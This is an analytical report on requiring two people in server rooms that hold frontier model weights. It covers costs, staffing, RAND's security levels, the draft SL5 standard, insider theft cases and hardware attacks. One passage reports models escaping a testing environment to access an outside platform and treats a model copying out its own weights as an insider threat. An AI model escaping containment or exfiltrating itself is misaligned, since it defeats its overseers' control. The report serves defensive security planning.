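A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford the second person's wages. At $2 an hour each, 16,384 GPUs cost $287 million a year. The highest estimate for adding a second person in six zones, $6.1 million, is about 2 percent of that. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, which would cost $1.75 billion a year, it is about 0.3 percent, although a site that large might have more than six zones.

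Finding the people is harder. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that 53 percent of data center operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Competitors had hired staff away from 28 percent of operators, and 38 percent reported a skills gap among junior and mid-level operations staff. Uptime Institute's *UI Staffing Survey 2025* (2025) found that junior facilities staff were in the shortest supply and had the highest turnover. These figures cover data centers in general, most of which don't need people who can pass intensive vetting.

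Vetting for a US government clearance also takes 90 to 365 days, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026*. If a company needs 68 people and a fifth of them leave each year, it has to replace about 14 a year. If vetting takes a year, the company needs at least 14 candidates in the process at all times, or 28 if half of them fail.

Annual turnover may be higher than a fifth. In the ClearanceJobs survey, 78 percent of people with clearances were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year, though people who answer a job site's survey may be more restless than their colleagues. Red Zone custodians would also be hard to keep because they would spend long shifts in a windowless room without a phone, mostly waiting, and would have to accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on future jobs. A good technician can probably find more interesting work elsewhere.

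Higher pay would help with this. A raise of $20,000 for all 68 people would cost about $1.4 million a year before benefits, which is trivial compared with the cost of the GPUs. But funding a post doesn't always fill it. The Virginia Department of Corrections had funding for its security positions but filled an average of only 84 percent of them over a decade. Officers worked extra hours and burned out, and supervisors took over the work of line staff.

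If the AI company also filled 84 percent of its 68 positions, it would have 57 people, enough for five of the six zones. It could close the sixth or ask everyone to work overtime, which would leave tired people watching each other. It might also be tempted to relax the vetting. With a crew of 12 for scheduled visits, the company would avoid most of this pressure and could be much more selective about whom it hired.

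## Who has proposed two-person access for servers that hold frontier model weights?

Thiergart and colleagues proposed the two-person requirement costed in the last section. Their draft takes its name and goal from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels for AI companies, each based on the attackers that a system should be able to stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom held senior jobs at frontier AI companies.

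Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical access | Approval by more than one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights mostly in guarded commercial data centers | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Only authorized people may enter; visits restricted and logged | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines; regular searches for intruders and unauthorized devices | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, for each full copy of the weights |
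| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Guards and digital systems on every route; neither one person nor a pair can get in without further approval | A wait of at least 24 hours, so that several people can block a change to the code that handles the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone | As at SL3 and SL4 |

Protection against insiders starts at SL3, but at that level it mostly limits what they can do through a computer. Two people have to approve a change to sensitive code, while a technician with a valid badge can still enter the server room alone.

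At SL4, the guards and digital systems must ensure that "no single individual or pair of individuals" gets in without further approval or validation. This is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule, because two corrupt technicians would still have to get past somebody else. The requirement applies only to entry, not to what people do once they are inside.

RAND's summary of SL5 uses the phrase "supervised access for everyone", which covers what people do once inside. The phrase doesn't specify whether the supervisor is a colleague beside the rack or a guard watching a screen. Two-person integrity is stricter because both people must be able to recognize a wrong act.

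### Why physical access matters more at the higher levels

As a company tightens its limits on how much data can leave through the network, carrying the data out by hand becomes relatively more attractive. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, researchers may run any code on the weights, but each can take out only 1 gigabyte a month, and no more than 50 accounts have this privilege. Removing a one-terabyte model would take one researcher 1,000 months, or 83 years, and would take all 50 working together 20 months.

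The real margin may be smaller. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy could still be useful, and advises companies to assume that the data worth stealing is at most a tenth of the model's size. In that case, 50 conspirators would need two months to steal it. Limits on the network would not stop a technician from walking out with an unencrypted drive in an afternoon.

SL5 also includes protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. This is a sensible addition to a two-person rule, because gangs in Belfast and Kent easily got around shared control of cash by seizing employees' families. The draft standard has no control for this so far, though its authors expect to add many other controls.

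RAND says the levels are a rough guide to what a set of measures can achieve, not a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Measures that would slow work or change a company's culture were the most controversial, and constant supervision in the server room would surely do both.

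### The draft SL5 standard

The task force behind the draft is part of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It began work in March 2025 and wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues focused version 0.1, published in March 2026, on measures that take years to prepare, because six months is too short to construct a shielded building or vet a new workforce. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

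The two-person rule is in a control called PE-2(3), which builds on a NIST control that requires an escort for anyone who lacks the right clearance, authorization or need for access. The NIST control doesn't require two people, but Thiergart and colleagues add that "two authorized individuals must be present at all times". They allow only people with the highest of five internal clearances to enter a Red Zone unescorted. Someone with that clearance must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors, and the company must log everything the visitors do.

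The escort requirement also applies to the company's senior staff. For example, two engineers with the second-highest clearance can't go in together to inspect a network switch without an escort.

The draft is more lenient toward vendors than RAND's SL4, which never lets third parties near the protected machines. As a reason for caution, RAND cites a news report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, set up several front companies just to get one mechanic inside with a USB device. An escort might have noticed the mechanic plugging it in, but a ban on outside mechanics would not have relied on that.

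#### The five clearances

The draft assigns every job in the company a Sensitivity Level, or SenL, from 1 to 5. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
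| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, and acknowledgment of dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Special procedures for custodians of the weights, intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, and restrictions on later employment |

Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US government clearance applicants. The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND suggests extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, even at SL3, which is meant for much weaker attackers. The intensive monitoring at SenL-5 may make up for some of the difference, since it can reveal a new debt or a strange pattern of logins before the next screening.

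#### Does the rule apply to offices?

A Red Zone can be much larger than a server room. Thiergart and colleagues include every place from which staff can reach the protected network, and give offices in San Francisco as an example. The rule on unescorted access would then apply to researchers at their desks.

Suppose 200 researchers work in such an office. The company could give all of them SenL-5, although that level is meant for custodians of the weights. For comparison, RAND's SL3 would let only 20 people copy the weights, and some of RAND's experts wanted to limit all access to the low tens of people. Alternatively, the company could keep the researchers at lower levels and escort them all day, which would take 20 escorts on every shift if each could watch ten people.

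Having two people present would be easy in a busy office, at least until the evening, but the clearance would be the main expense. It would make more sense to apply the full rule only to rooms that contain Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems with direct access to the weights, and to use a less strict one for offices.

The SL5 Task Force may be moving toward rules that apply to Weight Enclaves rather than to whole Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues also have a preview copy of the standard, marked as updated on June 4, 2026, but still numbered 0.1. In that copy, the task force's *Personnel Screening* ties vetting to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, but *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 and two-person integrity for Red Zones as a whole. The copy is on what appears to be a private computer rather than the task force's website, so both wordings may still change.

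### Two people for commands

A separate control, AC-3(2), requires dual authorization for certain commands. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose the commands, but they emphasize operations that involve protected models or the cryptographic keys that secure them. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian, so the other may have a lower clearance.

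For example, an engineer might ask to export a model for use at another site. The request would name the model and the destination, and a custodian would have to approve it before the export could begin. The company could enforce this by splitting the decryption key between the engineer and the custodian so that neither could use it alone. If the copy traveled on a drive, the company would still need the procedures for moving media described earlier.

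Code signing should be among the commands that the company chooses. The draft bans interactive programming in Weight Enclaves, so staff can't improvise commands there, and all software must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Anyone able to sign software alone could approve a program that prepares the weights for theft. RAND avoids this by requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code and allowing no bypass through emergency overrides or direct access to the files.

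#### A ban on cameras

Thiergart and colleagues also ban cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones to prevent eavesdropping. The control concerns devices for collaboration, so they may have meant webcams rather than security cameras. Read literally, though, the ban would rule out a remote observer and any recording of what happened at the rack, which could make the second person in the room more important than they intended.

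The two people in the room would then be the only witnesses to each other's work, and supervisors would have no video to compare with a partner's record. The motion detectors that the draft requires would show that somebody was in the room, but not what they were doing. Wired security cameras whose recordings stay inside the protected area would carry some risk, but it seems smaller than the risk of having no independent record.

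### Have the AI companies endorsed it?

The draft's acknowledgments list 19 people, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, who holds the top security job at OpenAI. They also list Vijay Bolina, who formerly held the equivalent job at Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director.

These names show that people who know the companies' systems helped shape the draft, but not that any company has adopted it. Thiergart and colleagues note that listing contributors "does not necessarily represent their personal views or endorsement" of everything in the document. A head of security may want a strict standard ready in case the company needs it in 2029, but oppose following it now.

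Clinton and Bolina also appear in RAND's acknowledgments, as does Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud. The two documents involve some of the same people, so their agreement on supervised access is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Can a company vet its own custodians?

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a company can screen out a state's agents, and they list this first among their open questions. A company can interview an applicant's references and search public records, but it can't look through intelligence files. RAND points out that a state may also train people for years before they apply. The best of these candidates would have spotless records.

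The draft raises several ways governments could help, such as classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. In the June copy, the SL5 Task Force turns these into two options, a formal partnership that relies on government investigators, which it considers the strongest, and the SenL system, which companies can run on their own.

AI companies employ many foreign citizens, and the paper doesn't settle what would count as equivalent screening for them or for staff at offices abroad. It also raises the question of whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it proposes. The most intrusive requirements might be hardest to apply in California, where many AI researchers live.

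Thiergart and colleagues argue that the limits of private vetting make dual authorization more important. But the second person will have passed only the same weak vetting.

The buildings pose a similar problem. The draft has the company's chief security officer or site security manager certify that a Red Zone meets the requirements, and it asks whether that gives meaningful assurance. The NSA's experience suggests it might not, since the agency had declared many of its security measures complete before outside auditors found the unlocked racks.

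Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national U.S. program covering personnel and facilities as well as hardware and software. Like the task force, the program aims to make SL5 available in case the country needs it. As a proposal, it doesn't oblige any company to put a second person in a server room.

### Milder guidance

RAND's later guide to baseline controls offers easier advice for companies that don't expect a billion-dollar attack. It recommends badges and biometric readers, guards, and cameras for facilities that house AI systems, with video and access logs kept for 90 days. It also recommends requiring more than one form of identification to enter critical areas, so that a cloned badge isn't enough.

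These entry controls would stop a stranger, and they could help investigators find out which employee was in the room before a drive disappeared. But an authorized employee could still be alone with the servers every night. Allowing this is reasonable for many AI systems, because their weights may be worth less than a second technician's wages.

The guide's cameras would also create the record that the SL5 draft may forbid, so a company moving from the baseline to SL5 may not be able to keep every control it already has.

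The Secure Controls Framework, a catalog of more than 1,500 security controls for organizations of all kinds, already includes a stricter option, a two-person rule for physical access. An AI company could adopt that rule before the SL5 standard is finished.

### What have companies promised, and what does the law require?

By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that match security requirements to what a model can do. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and treats such policies as voluntary commitments. Companies can revise these policies, so it matters what each one promises and when.

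In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4. They included two-party authorization for access to model weights. This requires two parties to approve access, but it doesn't by itself forbid a technician from being alone with a server.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security roughly in line with RAND's levels, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. If the company applied all of RAND's physical controls for SL4, neither one person nor a pair could reach the protected machines without further approval. But a company can aim for the same overall strength with different measures, so the recommendation doesn't commit Google DeepMind to two-person access.

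The EU's AI Act is binding but less specific. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary. The Act itself doesn't mention two-person access, and a provider could argue that guards, locked racks and cameras are adequate.

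## Would two-person access stop the theft of frontier model weights?

Two-person access would make it much harder to steal weights from inside a server room, but it would do almost nothing to stop theft over a network. Most of the people caught taking AI secrets so far used accounts and networks. As companies secure these, though, thieves have more reason to attempt physical theft from the server room.

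### Where are the weights?

A company usually has copies of a model's weights in several places:

- On storage drives, where the company can encrypt them. A thief who takes a drive then needs the key as well.
- In the memory of accelerators, the chips that run the model (usually GPUs). The chips need readable weights to compute with, which makes them attractive to physical attackers, as Thiergart and colleagues point out.
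- On the connections between chips, servers and buildings. The SL5 draft calls for encryption even on the short links between neighboring accelerators.
- In backups, which may sit in another building for months. RAND recommends regular backups in secure locations, but a two-person rule at the main data center doesn't protect a backup that one person can reach somewhere else.

A thief may need access to only one or two servers. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, a server with eight of them holds about 1.5 terabytes, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the same model would need two servers. The memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief who wants the readable copy of the weights has to work on the server while it's running.

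### Which thefts could a second person stop?

RAND lists 38 methods for stealing model weights, seven of which involve unauthorized physical access. Two of those seven are an armed break-in and a military takeover, which an unarmed colleague could do little to stop. A two-person rule for the server room would leave most of the 38 methods uncovered, although the list doesn't show how often thieves use each one.

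| Route | Effect of a second person in the room | What usually helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | None | Limits on outbound data |
| Misuse of a valid account | None | A second approver for each request |
| Removed drive | Blocks it, if the person is honest and attentive | Encryption, with the key held elsewhere |
| Implanted device | May expose it | Control over every part that enters the room |
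| Probing of running hardware | Delays it and probably exposes it | Hardware that detects tampering and erases its data |
| Tampered delivery | None at the factory; may expose a swap on site | Inspection against a trusted record |
| Model that copies itself out | None | Limits on outbound data |

Two-person access would not directly stop an intruder who breaks in remotely from another country, because that intruder never enters the room. The two people could still help indirectly by noticing if someone connects an isolated server to an outside network.

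An employee with a valid account can copy weights from a desk, where a guard at the server room door would not see it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a control against this. Anyone who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second party, and the permission expires after a limited time. The approver can be anywhere, so this is dual authorization rather than a two-person rule for physical access.

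The two-person rule works best against someone removing a drive, because the partner can see the drive come out and check that it goes where the work order says. If the drive is encrypted and the key is elsewhere, the thief gets nothing useful. The partner then matters mainly when someone has made a mistake, such as forgetting to encrypt the drive.

An implanted device is harder to recognize. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A partner could watch someone plug in such a cable without suspecting anything. Allowing only parts from a sealed stock would be safer, because the partner would have to check a serial number instead of judging whether a cable looks suspicious. In a shielded room with limited network connections, a device would also have trouble sending out a terabyte of data. The thief might have to come back to collect the data,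 which would give a partner another chance to notice.

A second person can't see a flaw inside a chip, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism.

The last route in the table has a recent precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The incident shows that models can get past the limits of a test environment without anyone carrying hardware, though it isn't the same as a model stealing its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect many of the defenses against states to work against it too, but a second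 technician would help only if the model had persuaded a person to assist it.

An attacker may also be able to do without the weights. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation. The copy may be worse than the original, but no control on the server room would prevent distillation.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

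The best argument for requiring a second person is a weakness in current hardware. Confidential computing is a set of processor features meant to protect data while a computer is using it. The processor isolates a program's memory so that even the server's administrator can't read it. Through a check called attestation, it can also prove to a distant computer that it's a genuine chip running approved software. A company could refuse to send its weights to any server that failed this check.

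These features mainly defend against people who control the server's software. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products are not designed to stop physical attacks. They add that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor, so a weakness in that processor can affect the accelerators too.

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that showed why this exclusion matters. With physical access to a server and control of some of its software, they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors while confidential computing was turned on. Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, defeated similar protections on older servers.

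An insider with a few minutes alone at a server might therefore be able to undo a protection that would withstand a skilled remote attacker. A partner would make this much harder, because someone attaching unfamiliar equipment inside an open server can't easily pass it off as a drive replacement. The partner could also raise an alarm, and the SL5 draft would give guards five minutes to respond to one in a room where protected material is outside locked containers.

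A two-person rule wouldn't cover every version of such an attack. Someone who extracts the right keys may be able to make an untrusted machine pass attestation, and could do this with a server bought for the purpose, in a building where the company doesn't control access. The company would therefore also need to keep a list of its own machines and refuse to send weights to any other, even one that passes attestation.

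Better hardware may eventually make the second person less important. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever the data is readable, possibly with chips that erase their secrets when they detect an attack. But they say such features take years to develop, and companies have to influence chipmakers early in the design process. Until such hardware is available, a company has to keep people away from servers that are running, or closely watch anyone who has access to them.

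### How have insiders taken AI secrets so far?

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. His job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centers where Google trains its models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He copied the material on his company laptop, so he did not need to enter a server room.

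Google already had guards, cameras, badge readers and software that logged file transfers. In December 2023 it detected another upload, and Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned, around December 29, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload.

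Ding was in China for part of that December. On three days, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office building in the United States, which made it look as if Ding had come to work. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. Investigators discovered the badge scans by watching video of the entrance.

If a server room had relied on badges alone to count people, the same favor of scanning a colleague's badge could have made one person look like two. The indictment doesn't accuse the colleague who scanned the badge of taking part in the theft, and people who would never steal may still scan a badge for a friend. A vestibule with a fingerprint reader would have prevented one person from being counted as two.

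In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out seven convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but he let the seven for stealing trade secrets stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) adds that Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret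 theft*.

#### Later cases

OpenAI has made a similar accusation about hardware designs, alleging that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). If the accusation is true, this theft also didn't require entering the server room.

In another case, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of using, or trying to use, a hidden device to record conversations. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that OpenAI found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, which the engineer had no authority to enter. As of mid-October he had entered no reported plea, and the law presumes him innocent. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

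A two-person rule for server rooms would not have covered the conference room. The case shows that a company may have valuable secrets outside its servers. A recorder in a conference room might pick up plans, or details that help someone attack the servers later.

In February 2026, prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google, along with the husband of one of them, with stealing secrets about a phone processor. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) describes one sister as a hardware engineer and the other as an intern. These are only allegations, but they illustrate why it is worth checking whether two people are related before letting them witness each other's access.

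#### What about weights themselves?

None of these cases involved the theft of model weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks came from copies the companies had given to outsiders, so requiring a second person in the companies' own server rooms would not have prevented either one.

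This record counts against making the two-person rule a company's first security measure, but less than it seems to, because documents are much easier to send over a network than weights. If Ding's 1,000 files averaged one megabyte each, they totaled about one gigabyte, or 1/2,000 the size of a two-terabyte model. A thief who wanted the whole model might have found it easier to carry out a drive.

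The known cases include only those that somebody detected. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. An upload leaves a log that investigators can find later, but a person who copies a drive alone in a room may leave almost no trace. Physical thefts may be rare, or companies may be failing to notice them.

### How much does a second person add to other safeguards?

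How much two-person access would help depends on the company's other defenses. As an invented example, suppose that with weak defenses, 100 thefts would succeed, 90 through accounts and networks and 10 through server rooms. If a second person stopped half of the server-room thefts, the rule would prevent 5 of the 100.

| Other defenses | Thefts with one person in the room | Thefts with two | Thefts the second person prevents |
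|---|---|---|---|
| Weak everywhere | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Network defenses stop 90% of network thefts | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| The same, but 20 of the blocked thieves succeed through the room instead | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| The same, and better hardware stops 90% of the thefts in the room | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

A two-person rule is most useful when the network is well protected but the hardware isn't. A frontier company that has started to limit outbound data but is still waiting for tamper-resistant accelerators may soon be in this position. When the hardware improves, the rule prevents far fewer thefts.

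Encryption under separately held keys protects drives and backups at all hours and in every building, while a second person protects only the room they're in. But the accelerators must have access to the key or the decrypted data while the model runs, so there is a readable copy of the weights in memory. A watchful second person adds the most protection against theft of that copy.

Limits on outbound data work against hackers, dishonest employees and AI models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these limits help only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company legitimately needs to send. Compressing the model to a tenth of its size would cut the 23-day transfer in the earlier example to a little over two days, so someone still has to watch for unusual traffic. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and said it hoped to lower them enough that it would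 very probably detect a theft before it was complete.

Unlike a human witness, hardware that erases its data when someone tampers with it still works if both technicians are corrupt. False alarms are a drawback, but less serious for model weights than for a unique cryptographic key. If an accelerator erases its copy by mistake, the company can load another from storage and lose only some computing time.

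Fewer visits also mean fewer opportunities for theft, but the risk doesn't fall in proportion to the hours, because a thief may need only one visit.

A company starting from nothing should probably encrypt its weights, separate the keys, require a second approver for access and limit outbound data before it requires technicians to work in pairs. Once it has cut physical visits to a few a day, though, sending two people on each is cheap enough that there is little reason to let anyone work alone.

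### A secure module for weights

A more ambitious solution is to build hardware that never releases the weights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible security projects by importance. They put confidential computing fourth and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be a tamper-resistant device built to protect weights from theft or misuse.

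A weight module could work like the hardware security modules at the root key ceremonies, which sign data without revealing the key. It would accept a question and return the model's answer while keeping the weights inside. But the technical problem is much larger. Two terabytes of weights are about 60 billion times the size of a typical 32-byte encryption key, and the module would need to contain powerful accelerators or keep the weights encrypted all the way to them.

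Researchers also need fuller access than customers do. They may want to adjust the weights or study how particular parts of the model behave, and each extra function adds a possible way to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem in current accelerators, where an attacker might combine individually permitted operations to extract data the system should protect. A module that only runs a finished model would be easier to secure than one that also supports research and training.

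Maintenance could be simpler if technicians replaced a failed module as one sealed unit and the module erased its weights before anyone removed it. The two people on a visit would then mostly check serial numbers and seals, which takes less expertise than judging whether work inside a running server is suspicious.

The high ranking shows that experts think the project is important, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build it at the necessary scale. Calling it tamper-proof also overstates what most hardware can do. A module that made an attack slow and obvious would still be a large improvement, and a second person might then be useful mainly for noticing the attempt.

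### How would the rule fare against three adversaries?

#### A lone employee

The two-person rule works best against one dishonest person who has a reason to be in the server room. A technician working alone might remove a drive or attach equipment to a server. If a competent partner is watching, the technician has to deceive or recruit that partner, who may report an attempt at recruitment.

But a lone employee can also use an account. Ding seems closer to a lone employee than to a foreign agent. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. To stop someone like him from taking weights, a company would need to control what his account could copy. If his job also allowed him into the server room, two-person access would then stop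 him from going in alone to take them.

#### A criminal group

A criminal group might break in over the internet, bribe an employee or threaten one. A two-person rule for physical access does nothing against the online break-in, makes bribery harder, and may do little against threats if the group can reach both people's families.

A prompt report from the victims helps less when weights are stolen than when cash is. Police can recover a van full of cash, but once a group has copied the weights and sent them elsewhere, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. A technician under threat therefore shouldn't be able to obtain readable weights, even with a partner's help. Leaving the decryption keys with remote approvers would prevent this for stored copies.

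Even so, it may be reasonable to defend against criminals without putting two people in every room. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections to stop organized criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders, but put sophisticated insiders and state attackers out of scope. It emphasized approval for account access, software controls and limits on outbound data.

#### A state with a billion dollars

The cost of bribing a second technician is almost irrelevant to the state attacker that the SL5 draft assumes. If the state paid each recruit $20 million, recruiting a second person would use up another 2 percent of its budget.

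The greater obstacle is the risk of exposure. A state service usually wants to keep its operation secret, and an employee who reports a recruitment attempt could ruin years of preparation. The service might avoid this risk by placing its own people at the company. If it had two agents among 12 technicians and the company drew pairs at random, the two would work together about once in 66 visits. With one visit a day, they would wait a little over two months on average, which is short compared with the years a service can spend on an operation.

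The service could also bypass the technicians and attack the supply chain, the network or a less protected backup. To illustrate the resources involved, RAND notes that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that the director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Only a few of those hackers would work on any one company, but the service can try several routes at once and use whichever works.

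Two-person access is worthwhile against this attacker as one of many safeguards. It rules out the easiest physical theft, in which one recruited technician spends a few minutes alone with a server. It can't make the weights safe by itself, even if the rule required three or four technicians instead of two.

### When does the rule add real protection?

Two-person access adds real protection under these conditions:

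- Someone in the room could get at readable weights, or could change the hardware in a way that would reveal them later.
- The company has already made it hard to copy the weights through an account or a network.
- The partner understands the work, can see it and can stop it.
- The company checks everything that people bring in and take out.
- Every other copy of the weights, including backups and copies at partner companies, has protection of similar strength.

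A two-person rule at the server room mostly just records repairs if an engineer can download the weights from a desk, if the second person can't tell a normal repair from an attack, or if the system counts badges without checking who is carrying them. That record can still help investigators work out who handled a missing drive, and it can clear an honest technician.
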